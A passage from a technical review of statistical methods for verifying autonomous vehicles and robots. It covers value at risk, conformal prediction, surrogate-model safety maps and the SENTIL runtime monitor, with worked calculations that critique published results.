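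For these reasons, the usual sample-size formulas do not apply to the combined estimate. Pomalapally and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality for choosing the number of runs in a single scenario, but give no confidence interval for any route. If a route has to pass a threshold, an engineer can simulate it directly and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. For the shuffled route, where the estimate of p is 0.310, the interval is about 0.28 to 0.34, far below the predicted 0.426.

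### Bounds from splitting the problem differently

Other methods give up some of this flexibility to obtain a bound. Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, also analyse sequences of scenarios, but they use a probabilistic model of the system instead of stored runs. Their proof rules bound the probability of an error even if the order of the scenarios is unknown.

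*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) splits the system into components instead of splitting the route. One example is an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if the air is clear. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. A proof covers these conditions, and simulation is needed only for other conditions.

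Suppose the proof covers 70% of scenarios, and tests show with 95% confidence that the brake works in at least 90% of the others. Then, with the same confidence, the brake works in at least 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97% of all scenarios, as long as the manufacturers' guarantees hold and the 70% figure is right. Vin and colleagues applied this method to a braking system and a drone, and in both cases obtained stronger guarantees than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

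## Four lane-keeping networks: measuring how badly a requirement is broken

Every estimate so far has counted a run as a success or a failure, so two controllers can have the same satisfaction probability even if one fails by centimetres and the other by metres. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead used the robustness of each run to rank four neural networks that steer a simulated car.

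### The worst fifth of ten runs

Robustness varies from run to run, so it has a probability distribution. The satisfaction probability p is the probability that robustness is above zero. Two measures common in finance describe the low end of this distribution in more detail. Both are defined for quantities where higher is worse, so Lindemann and colleagues apply them to the negative of the robustness.

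- The value at risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β.
- The conditional value at risk at level β is the average cost in the worst 1 − β share of runs.

Suppose ten runs of car A have robustness 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 metres. The costs are these values with their signs reversed, from −1.4 up to 0.1. At level 0.8, the value at risk is the eighth cost, −0.3, so 80% of the runs keep a margin of at least 0.3 metres. The conditional value at risk is the average of the last two costs, −0.2 and 0.1, which is −0.05. Suppose car B matches car A in the first nine runs but breaks the requirement by 3.1 metres in the tenth.

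| Measure | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful runs | 90% | 90% |
| Average cost | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| Value at risk, level 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Conditional value at risk, level 0.8 | −0.05 | 1.45 |
| Value at risk, level 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The value at risk at level 0.8 ignores how bad the worst fifth is, so it can't tell the cars apart. The conditional value at risk can. When 1 − β is not a whole number of runs, one can calculate it as the minimum over all numbers a of

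a + (average of max(cost − a, 0)) / (1 − β)

For car A, the minimum is at a = −0.3, which gives −0.3 + 0.05/0.2 = −0.05 again.

### Four networks on a double left turn

Each of the four neural networks steered a car through a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 km/h. Two networks had learned to imitate the steering of one of CARLA's built-in controllers. One of them received the car's full state, and the other received only the car's distance from the path, its heading error and how fast the path was turning. The other two had learned from the same built-in controller using a control barrier function, which defines a set of safe states that the steering must keep the car within. One of these also received the full state, and the other used dashboard camera images to estimate the car's distance from the path.

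Each network steered the car in 1,000 runs. The car started up to 1 metre from the path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off the path's heading, and random noise disturbed the steering. The table gives the share of runs that met each requirement, followed by an upper bound on the value at risk at level 0.85. The bound has 99% confidence.

| Requirement | Imitation, full state | Barrier, full state | Barrier, camera | Imitation, partial state |
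|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always within 2.25 m of the path | 97.5%, −0.17 | 86.3%, 0.14 | 36.4%, 0.58 | 0.5%, 1.25 |
| 2. The same, but only after 10 s | 97.5%, −0.17 | 100%, −0.94 | 37.7%, 0.56 | 0.5%, 1.25 |
| 3. Gets within 1.25 m in the first 5 s and stays there for 5 s | 100%, −0.58 | 99.8%, −0.16 | 83.0%, 0.20 | 42.0%, 1.25 |
| 4. After 10 s, returns within 5 s from any drift beyond 1.25 m, and stays for 5 s | 70.3%, 0.09 | 97.4%, −0.02 | 0%, 1.25 | 2.6%, 1.25 |
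| 5. When beyond 1.25 m, heads back within 2 s for at least 1 s | 100%, −0.58 | 100%, −0.47 | 50.3%, 0.43 | 24.7%, 1.25 |

The two networks with the full state were far better than the others. All 137 of the barrier network's violations of the first requirement happened in the first ten seconds, since it never violated the second requirement. The imitation network settled quickly, but all 25 of its violating runs were more than 2.25 metres off the path at some point after ten seconds. Lindemann and colleagues conclude that the imitation network is less risky at the start and the barrier network is less risky afterwards.

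This value at risk does not reverse the ranking by share of successful runs on any of the five requirements. It is more informative than the share when the networks' shares are equal or close. On the third requirement, the two full-state networks differ by two failures in 1,000 runs, which could easily be chance, but the imitation network's guaranteed margin is 58 centimetres and the barrier network's is only 16. On the fifth, neither network failed, but their values at risk still differ.

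The average cost sometimes reverses the order. For the first requirement, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.38 for the barrier network and −0.25 for the imitation network, although the barrier network failed five times as often. The barrier network's good runs were good enough to outweigh its bad ones. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation network because the barrier network's distribution has a long tail of bad runs. The 99% intervals also overlap, so the difference in averages is inconclusive.

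### One sample bounds the whole curve

The bounds in the table come from the distribution function F(z), the probability that the cost is at most z. For a single z, this is an ordinary success probability, and the Okamoto bound limits the error of the observed share F̂(z). To read off a quantile, one needs F at a point that the data determine, so a bound for one z chosen in advance is not enough. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all values of z together:

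P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds Δ) ≤ 2e^(−2kΔ²)

Here k is the number of runs. The right-hand side is the same as in Okamoto's two-sided bound, so the 18,445 runs that are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence are also enough to estimate the entire curve to within 0.01. This is possible because the errors at neighbouring values of z come from nearly the same runs, so they are mostly the same.

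For 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, Δ is 0.0515. The upper bound on the value at risk at level 0.85 is then the smallest cost that at least 90.15% of the runs (85% + 5.15%) stay at or below, which is the 902nd smallest. The lower bound uses 79.85% (85% − 5.15%) and is the 799th smallest.

At level 0.95, the same rule would need 100.15% of the runs, so it gives no finite upper bound. With 1,060 runs, it would give one. Lindemann and colleagues nevertheless report finite bounds at this level, which seem to come from the worst run or nearly the worst. On the third requirement, for example, the full-state barrier network failed only twice, but its reported bound is positive, so it must come from one of those two runs.

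The worst of 1,000 runs is a valid upper bound, since the chance that all 1,000 stay below the 95% level is about 5 × 10⁻²³. But it is a poor basis for comparing controllers. At level 0.95, the barrier network overtakes the imitation network on the fifth requirement, with −0.32 against −0.13, and this reversal may be due to a single run. The bound is also very loose. For the full-state imitation network on the first requirement, the printed figure is 0.46, but the value at risk at level 0.95 is below zero, because 975 successes in 1,000 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval that puts the success probability above 0.95 at 99% confidence.

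### Why the worst case needs a limit

The conditional value at risk, like the expected damage per run in the audit of checking tools, has no useful upper bound unless the loss from a run is limited. Lindemann and colleagues therefore cut off the robustness at −1.25 metres. This discards some of the information the measure was meant to provide, because a car 3.5 metres from the path gets the same score as one 10 metres from it.

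Even with the cut-off, Lindemann and colleagues' formula gives very wide intervals. For the full-state imitation network and the first requirement, the interval at level 0.85 goes from −2.35 to 1.44, even though the cut-offs limit every cost to between −2.25 and 1.25. They call the bounds very conservative and drop the measure for the other four requirements.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a tighter bound on the same data. It allows at most 5.15% of the probability to lie at the worst possible cost without appearing in the sample. The worst 15% then consists of this 5.15% and the worst 9.85% of the observed runs. Its average, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.4 instead of 1.44. If costs could reach 10 metres, the same runs would give a bound of about 3.4.

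In 2025, Budde and colleagues built this approach into MODES, which now reports quantiles (another name for values at risk) and conditional values at risk with confidence intervals. Since all the intervals come from the same band around F, they all hold simultaneously at the stated confidence, however many measures the engineer requests. The tool takes the tail from the low end, which suits rewards. When it is applied directly to robustness, its 0.2-quantile is the negative of the value at risk at level 0.8.

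One test model had 17 billion states. With 100 runs, the 0.3-quantile of its reward was between 9 and 11, and the average of the lowest 30% was between 4.56 and 10.14. With 1,000 runs, these intervals shrank to 10 to 11 and 7.28 to 9.21. For another model, MODES could not find a limit for the reward. It still gave an interval for the quantile, but none for the conditional value at risk. (The published point estimate for that model, 0.35, can't be right either, because the average of the lowest 30% can't exceed the 0.3-quantile, which was 0.13. It equals the estimated mean, so the tool probably printed the mean.)

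An upper bound on a quantile can stay loose however many runs are sampled. Suppose the cost is 1 in half of all runs and 2 in the other half. The 0.5-quantile is 1, but a sound upper bound stays at 2, because even a tiny error in the estimate of F can move the quantile from 1 to 2. Robustness values cluster like this when many runs hit a cut-off.

### Bounding the next run

A distribution function describes all future runs. Conformal prediction answers a narrower question, how bad the next run may be, and it needs far fewer runs. The survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describes the basic procedure:

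1. Simulate K calibration runs and sort their costs from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate the rank r = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
3. Take the cost at rank r as the bound for the next run.

The next run's cost is then at or below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. If all K + 1 runs come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order. The chance that it is among the r lowest is therefore r/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ, and ties can only raise this chance. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

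For car A's ten runs and δ = 0.2, the rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth-smallest cost is −0.2, so the next run keeps a margin of at least 0.2 metres with probability at least 80%. For 95%, the rank is 11, which exceeds the number of runs, so the bound is infinite. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest cost among them.

The argument does not hold if the next run comes from a different distribution than the earlier runs, so *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust version for machines that behave differently from their simulator.

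### Why 95% for the next run is not 95% confidence in p

This method needs only 19 runs, compared with the thousands in earlier sections, but its guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Nearly every future run stays within the bound if the set happens to include a very bad run, but future runs often exceed it if the set contains only good ones. With 19 calibration runs, 38% of sets give a bound that holds for less than 95% of future runs, and 14% give one that holds for less than 90%.

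A bound below zero therefore does not show that p is at least 0.95. If a car has p = 0.9, all 19 calibration runs will still succeed with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, and the engineer would then wrongly conclude that p is at least 0.95. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 successful runs without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, say that three recent safety papers confuse the two kinds of statement. Those papers use a stricter version of conformal prediction, proved by Vovk, in which a stated share of calibration sets must lead to predictions with a stated accuracy. Coppola and Mazo use an example with two calibration runs to show how such a guarantee can hold without being very informative. Their program predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always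 right, if both runs were unsafe, and "safe" otherwise.

Suppose a run is unsafe with probability 0.6. The theorem guarantees, for instance, that at least 25% of calibration sets lead to a prediction that is right at least half the time. This holds only because 36% of the sets lead to the prediction "safe or unsafe", which is always right but uninformative. When the program predicts "safe", it is right only 40% of the time.

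This version can give a valid confidence interval for p, although Coppola and Mazo conclude that it cannot. An engineer could decide in advance to report "unsafe with probability at most 0.5" after a "safe" prediction and to report nothing otherwise. Whatever the true probability, this procedure would avoid a false report in at least 25% of campaigns, which is all that a 25% confidence interval requires. With more runs, the same kind of rule reaches useful confidence levels. Their advice to use the Clopper-Pearson interval for p is still sound, because that interval is informative for every number of failures.

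### Mapping safe and unsafe starting conditions

Conformal prediction can do something that a count of successes cannot, which is to say where in the scenario distribution the failures lie. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, introduced a method for this, and Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, extended it. A surrogate model is a cheap formula that predicts a run's robustness from its starting conditions. The program proceeds as follows:

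1. Draw starting conditions from a region, simulate them and calculate the robustness of each run.
2. Fit the surrogate to half of the runs.
3. Compare its predictions with the other half, and use the conformal rank rule to find a margin d for the prediction error.
4. Find the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions in the region. If the lowest minus d is above zero, call the region safe. If the highest plus d is below zero, call it unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and repeat.

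A poor surrogate makes d larger, so the program leaves more regions undecided, but the 95% guarantee for the next run still holds.

Qin and colleagues tested a lane-keeping system trained by reinforcement learning. The car had to come within 0.025 of the lane's centre line after two seconds and stay there until second 15. Using 100 simulations per region, the program labelled 77% of the starting conditions safe and 22% unsafe, with under 1% undecided. For an F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the map agreed less well with a dense grid of simulations. Robustness changed so irregularly with the starting conditions that the surrogate mostly fitted the failures, and the program labelled 96% of the space unsafe.

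The guarantee behind the labels is weaker than Qin and colleagues state. Under their theorem, p is at least 95% in a region labelled safe, but this takes the same unjustified step from the next run to p as the example with 19 runs. The program also examines hundreds of regions and picks out the safe ones by their results. A guarantee that holds on average over all calibration sets may not hold for the sets that happened to look good.

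Some of the tests also had too few runs. The test on a simulated artificial pancreas used ten simulations per region, leaving five for calibration. The rank rule requires the sixth-smallest calibration error for a 95% margin, so five errors can't give a finite one. With the same split, a region needs at least 38 simulations.

Qin and colleagues also used an F-16 manoeuvre to compare their verdicts with those based on value at risk and conditional value at risk. The methods disagreed about the safety of fewer than 3% of regions when each region had 100 or more simulations, but as many as 71% when each had five. Qin and colleagues recommend simulating the disputed regions again, which a later user could do with little effort.

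### Reusing a tube of positions

All of these methods start from the robustness of one particular requirement, so a new requirement means evaluating the runs again, or simulating new ones if the old ones weren't saved. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by bounding the machine's movements before bounding its robustness.

From 1,500 simulated runs, their program builds a tube made of one ellipsoid of likely states for each time step. It then uses another 1,500 runs to estimate how often a run leaves the tube. The resulting guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" because it has two levels. With a chosen confidence, the tube contains at least a calculated share of all runs. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this one applies to the specific tube the engineer has. Krasowski and colleagues left out conformal methods because existing ones for such tubes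 generally guarantee only an average across possible tubes.

For a given requirement, the program then finds the lowest and highest value of each predicate in each ellipsoid. It applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to these values to get an interval for the robustness of the whole formula. Every run that stays in the tube has a robustness in this interval. If the interval is entirely above zero, all of those runs meet the requirement. If it contains zero, the verdict is "undefined".

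They tried it on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor had to fly between 0.85 and 1.5 metres high for five seconds, with one second to reach the lower limit, and it could never move fast and rotate fast at the same time. The alternative was to calculate the robustness of 3,000 runs directly, using half to choose the interval and half to test it.

| | pacSTL | Robustness directly |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness interval | 0.035 to 0.131 | 0.063 to 0.120 |
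| Guaranteed share of runs in it | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Time for the requirement | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

(The confidence is 1 − 10⁻⁹ in both columns.)

The direct method gave a narrower interval that provably holds for more runs. It was slower mainly because its time includes 6.1 seconds of simulation, while pacSTL's simulations were already done. Using the tube is therefore worthwhile only if there are many requirements or if they change during operation. In a second experiment, two ships met head-on and the requirement depended on their positions. The program checked it in 82 milliseconds on average.

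The guaranteed 90.9% is also very cautious. When Krasowski and colleagues simulated another 150,000 quadrotor runs, all of them stayed within pacSTL's robustness interval. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 50,000 leaves the interval. An engineer who only wants to know p can get a tighter bound by counting the runs that meet the requirement. If all 1,500 test runs met it, p would be at least 98.6%, at the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

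### What the number depends on

The quadrotor's robustness of 0.035 has no clear unit. The height limits are in metres, the speed limit is in squared metres per second, and the rotation limit is in squared radians per second. Combining these limits with "and" means taking the smallest of their robustness values as if they were comparable. The fifth lane-keeping requirement has the same problem, because it combines a distance in metres with a heading in radians.

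The choice of units can change which controller looks more robust. Suppose a car must keep its distance and stay under a speed limit, and its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Controller A has margins of 0.5 metres and 0.4 metres per second, and controller B has margins of 0.45 metres and 1 metre per second. B is more robust, with 0.45 against A's 0.4. In kilometres per hour, the speed margins become 1.44 for A and 3.6 for B, so A is more robust, with 0.5 against B's 0.45. The satisfaction probability stays the same because changing units does not change the sign of a margin.

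Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing the margins by amounts that matter equally, such as the largest expected sensor error for each. They can also convert robustness into a cost, for example in money. Lindemann and colleagues show that their upper bounds remain valid for any cost that rises as robustness falls. But the ranking of the controllers may depend on the scale chosen.

For "always", robustness also reflects only the margin at the worst instant, not how long a violation lasts. Lindemann and colleagues mention several alternatives, including versions that average or accumulate the margins over time. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality and the conformal rank rule work with any of these because both methods need only one number per run.

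## A monitor that estimates probabilities while the car drives

Most of the estimates so far are made before the machine sets off. In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) present a program that estimates probabilities during the drive from the latest sensor readings. They ran it with the Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator, then in a real autonomous vehicle. The tests show that the program is fast enough to use while driving, but they don't establish that its probabilities are accurate.

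### From a reading to a verdict

SENTIL's requirements set a threshold on the probability that a whole formula holds, as in "with probability at least 0.99, no collision in the next ten seconds". Tiger and Heintz had already run a monitor for probabilistic STL on simulated drones in 2020, with thresholds on the probability at single instants, although Quansah and Bonnah write that no practical monitor existed before SENTIL.

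The program works as follows:

1. Before the drive, compare past sensor readings with the true values and collect the errors, either as differences or as ratios.
2. Fit a noise model to these errors. This can be a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians, or simply the stored errors themselves.
3. During the drive, draw many errors for each new reading and use them to generate candidates for the true signal.
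4. Check each candidate against the formula. Report the share with positive robustness, with a Wilson interval around it.

Suppose a sensor measures a gap of 5.3 metres, and its past errors were Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The probability that the true gap is above 5 metres is then about 99.87%.

An error is the reading minus the true value, so the program has to subtract it from a new reading. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether to add or subtract it. If a sensor reads 0.2 metres too far on average, adding the error would double this bias.

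To evaluate "always" quickly, SENTIL keeps a list of only the values that could still be the minimum of some time window. When a new value arrives, the program discards all larger earlier ones, because the new value will stay in the window longer. With gaps of 9, 7, 6, 5.5 and 8 metres, the list contains only 5.5 after the fourth reading, and 5.5 and 8 after the fifth. The first entry is always the minimum of the current window. Each value enters and leaves the list at most once, so the average work per reading doesn't grow with the length of the window. In one test with 100,000 readings, SENTIL took 8 milliseconds and RTAMT, an established STL monitor, took 280 milliseconds.

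### Fifteen minutes in a simulated city

The CARLA drive covered 8.2 kilometres in 15 minutes, including motorway merging, junctions and emergency braking. The requirement had three parts:

- the car's lateral error always stays below 0.3 metres
- the distance to obstacles always stays above 5 metres
- at every moment of a rolling 60-second period, the probability of no collision in the next ten seconds is at least 0.99

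Sensor data arrived 500 times a second, so SENTIL had 2 milliseconds to process each reading. Its median processing time was 0.64 milliseconds, and it processed 99% of readings within 1.83 milliseconds. Quansah and Bonnah don't report how many of the remaining 4,500 readings missed the deadline. Detecting a violation took 2.1 milliseconds on average, including network transfer. A monitor based on RTAMT needed 47 milliseconds per reading and could handle only 20 readings a second.

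After 347 seconds, the car reached a crowded junction. Its lateral error was within the limit and its planned path was clear, but the estimated probability of no collision fell to 0.94 because pedestrians might step into it. The alarm made the car slow down and keep a larger lateral distance, and the estimate rose back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds.

A monitor that only checked the fixed limits would have missed this. But it is a single event, and we don't know whether the car would have hit anyone without the alarm. One could test the estimate in a simulator by restarting from the same moment 1,000 times, with the intervention switched off and the pedestrians moving at random. If the estimate was right, about 60 runs would end in a collision. Quansah and Bonnah don't report such a test.

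They also don't report how many candidates SENTIL drew for each reading. In their fastest benchmark, the server took 170 milliseconds for 100,000 simulated runs. At that pace, 0.64 milliseconds allows about 380 draws, far fewer than the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires for an error of 0.01. The alarm at the junction doesn't need that precision. With 100 draws, an estimate of 0.94 has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.874 to 0.978, which is entirely below 0.99. Confirming that the probability is at least 0.99 takes more draws, because the lower end of the interval reaches 0.99 only after 368 draws without a collision.

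### Two hours on public roads

For the physical test, Quansah and Bonnah put a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about 55 dollars, in the trunk of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle drove 87 kilometres in the city and on highways in 120 minutes. SENTIL checked 60 formulas 85 times a second, for a total of 612,000 cycles. The average cycle took 9.57 milliseconds and the slowest took 11.09, so every cycle met the 11.76-millisecond deadline. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes.

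The program reported 23 violations. In three of them, the estimated probability of no collision fell below its threshold while the vehicle was merging into dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah don't compare these alarms with an independent record of how dangerous the situations were, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

An equal split of the computing time would give each formula 0.16 milliseconds on a processor much slower than the server's. Unless the probabilistic formulas took most of the total, they must have used very few draws.

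### Two tables that disagree about coverage

According to the study's main text, SENTIL's 95% Wilson intervals contain the true probability in 95% of trials. One appendix table contradicts this and another supports it. Both tables use 10,000 trials per row, but only the table that contradicts the claim gives the number of draws per trial, which was 100.

| True probability | Wilson, 100 draws | Clopper-Pearson, 100 draws | Second table, method and draws not given |
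|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.7% | 98.2% | – |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.0% | 96.6% | – |
| 0.3 | 93.8% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.7 | 93.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.9 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 95.4% |

An exact calculation supports the first table. With 100 draws and a true probability of 0.1, the Wilson interval contains 0.1 when there are 5 to 15 successes, which happens 93.6% of the time. The second table can't come from 100 draws with either method, because its values for 0.3 and 0.5 are several standard errors away from both columns. It probably comes from many more draws, which would bring Wilson's coverage at these probabilities close to 95%. The claim in the main text would then be true for large samples but not for 100 draws.

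Neither table includes a true probability above 0.9, although the collision requirement is 0.99. At a true probability of 0.99 with 100 draws, the Wilson interval's coverage is 92.1% and the Clopper-Pearson interval's is 98.2%. The Wilson interval misses the true probability only when a sample has three or more failures, so its misses would cause false alarms rather than missed dangers.

These trials used random draws with a known probability. They test the interval formulas, not whether the noise model matches the sensors.

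### Errors that outlast a reading

The noise model can distort the probability far more than the choice of interval can. Suppose the gap must always be above 5 metres, the measured gap stays at 5.3 metres for ten seconds, and the standard deviation of the error is again 0.1 metres. If the error is a constant unknown offset, the requirement holds with probability 99.87%. If the program draws a new independent error for each of the 5,000 readings, the probability is 0.9987 raised to the power 5,000, or about 0.1%.

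For "eventually", assuming independent errors has the opposite effect, which is more dangerous. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of readings, and the car needs to detect them at least once in ten readings. The chance of failure is one in ten billion if the misses are independent, but one in ten if a miss always lasts for all ten readings.

SENTIL appears to draw errors independently from one reading to the next. It collects past errors without keeping their order and, when it uses the stored errors directly, draws them at random with replacement. *SENTIL* describes the draws as independent, but this refers to different candidate signals, not to successive readings within one signal.

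A better model would draw one offset for each candidate signal and add a smaller new error at every reading. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes an STL monitor that separates errors this way, following an ISO standard on measurement accuracy. The monitor bounds both parts instead of assigning them probabilities.

In simulated driving tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that its detector sometimes missed. The length of these gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of missed readings. Even a detector that often missed the vehicle could be good enough if each gap was short. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues therefore recommend judging perception errors by how they develop over time.

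Errors also depend on the surroundings. In *EMPERROR* (2024), a Gaussian model that takes the scene into account imitates a real detector more closely than one that ignores it. SENTIL's noise model also leaves out pedestrians whom the detector missed completely, because each past error needs a reading to compare with the true value. During the drive, there is likewise no reading for a missed pedestrian to draw candidates around.

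### Predicted risks and actual collisions

The estimate at the junction also depends on where the pedestrians will go in the next ten seconds. SENTIL's published algorithms cover errors in current readings but not future movements, and Quansah and Bonnah don't describe the prediction model behind the 0.94.

More draws can't correct a wrong prediction. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested this with a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. Its planner used 20,000 samples per time step to estimate the collision risk. They deliberately made the robot too confident or not confident enough about its own position and about the pedestrians' movements. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

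| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Average predicted risk | Time steps too close to a person | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too low | too low | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| too high | too low | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| too high | too high | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

When both uncertainties were too low, the robot was too close to someone about 50 times as often as predicted. Part of this gap arises because the prediction covers a square with 0.8-metre sides around the robot, while the count includes anyone within 0.8 metres in any direction, which is about three times the area. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

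Raising the uncertainty as a precaution can make a robot less safe. When Serfling and colleagues made both uncertainties too high, the predicted risk fell by half and the robot behaved less safely. They call this "probability dilution". If a pedestrian could be almost anywhere, the probability that they are in any particular place, including the robot's path, is low.

*CoSel* (2026) finds a similar problem in a driving system that predicts the risk of possible trajectories. When the system used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user. Adding detections from roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, so many of the missed risks probably came from road users the car hadn't detected. The system overestimated risks in the middle range. For example, with both kinds of detections, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed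 frequency of 0.24.

Such comparisons are the most direct way to check a monitor's probabilities. For SENTIL, one would collect the moments with an estimate of about 0.94 and count how many led to a collision within ten seconds. The interventions would have to be switched off, because braking prevents the collisions being counted, so the check has to be run in simulation.

### 450,000 verdicts in one drive

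At 500 readings a second, a 15-minute drive produces 450,000 verdicts. If each comes with a 95% interval, an average of 22,500 intervals per drive miss the true probability, even if the noise model is perfect. A miss doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. For example, an interval from 0.995 to 0.999 can still give the right verdict when the true probability is 0.9995.

Correlation changes how the misses are distributed across drives, but not this average. If misses are independent, nearly every drive has about 22,500. If each error lasts for a whole drive, 95% of drives have no misses and the other 5% have 450,000. If errors last ten seconds, a drive has 90 such stretches, and the chance that none of them contains a miss is 0.95⁹⁰, about 1%.

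SENTIL has errors of both kinds. It draws new samples for every reading, so the sampling errors are independent. Errors in the noise model or the pedestrian predictions can last much longer.

*Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of guarantee. A "pointwise" guarantee covers a single verdict at a time chosen in advance. A "local" guarantee covers all verdicts about one moment, including later revisions. A "uniform" guarantee covers all verdicts in the run. A 95% interval for each reading gives only a pointwise guarantee. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the monitor's false-alarm rate stays below a limit over all sampling times together.

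The confidence sequences that Kueffner and colleagues studied don't solve this problem directly, because they track a single fixed probability, whereas the collision probability changes from one reading to the next. Dividing the permitted 5% among all the verdicts does work, whatever the correlation. The table shows how many draws without a failure are then necessary to confirm a probability of 0.99:

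| What the 95% covers | Permitted error per verdict | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each verdict separately | 1 in 20 | 368 |
| 90 stretches of ten seconds, with one shared error in each | 1 in 1,800 | 815 |
| All 450,000 verdicts | 1 in 9 million | 1,663 |
| All verdicts in a drive of unknown length, at the 450,000th reading | 1 in 6.7 trillion | 3,007 |

(The last row uses the 6/(π²i²) schedule described for the walking robot.)

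The second row follows a practice from satellite navigation. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) gives four in a million as the permitted probability of a false alert for one type of aircraft approach. If the noise is independent, engineers divide this by the 15 samples in the period. If the noise changes slowly, they commonly count only the independent samples and allow each sample the full four in a million. This is accurate only if the samples that count as one nearly always raise false alerts together, so it would not work for SENTIL's sampling errors, which are new at every reading.

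The full correction takes about 4.5 times as many draws as no correction. At the estimated pace of 380 draws in 0.64 milliseconds, 1,663 draws would take 2.8 milliseconds, too slow for 500 verdicts a second. At 50 verdicts a second, the correction still requires 1,434 draws, but the monitor has 20 milliseconds to make them. A pedestrian walks about 3 centimetres in that time, so the lower rate makes little difference.

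A simpler remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. Suppose the true probability stays at 0.995, and the program makes 100 draws per reading and raises an alarm whenever the estimate is below 0.99. It would raise false alarms at 9% of readings, or 45 times a second. Eight in a row, which take 16 milliseconds, would occur by chance in about one drive in 500. A real drop to 0.94 would trigger an alarm at more than 98% of readings.

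Engineers may accept a few false alarms if each one only makes the car slow down briefly. They could then limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) develops methods that do this for a continuing series of tests, whatever the correlation between them.

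These corrections account only for sampling error. If the prediction model underestimates how often pedestrians step into the road, every verdict can be wrong even with the strictest correction.

### What the current situation adds

An estimate made before the drive is an average over the scenario distribution. Suppose the collision probability is 0.1% at 99% of junctions and 6% at the remaining 1%. The average probability of no collision is then 0.9984, so the car meets a requirement of 0.99. More simulations would not change this result, because the true average is above the requirement. A monitor with an accurate model would report a probability of 0.94 at the dangerous junctions, in time for the car to slow down.

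A monitor also doesn't depend on assumptions about how often such junctions occur. If a car drives mostly through crowded city centres, the design-time average no longer applies, but a prediction based on current positions and speeds may still be valid.

Conformal prediction is an alternative to sampling from a noise model. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) uses it to give an interval for the STL robustness of the rest of the run from the current state.

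Engineers still need design-time simulation to find out whether the monitor makes the car safer, because its alarms change how the car drives and unnecessary braking can cause accidents. They can simulate complete runs with the monitor on and with it off, then compare the two satisfaction probabilities.

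## Comparing simulated and real runs of the same machine

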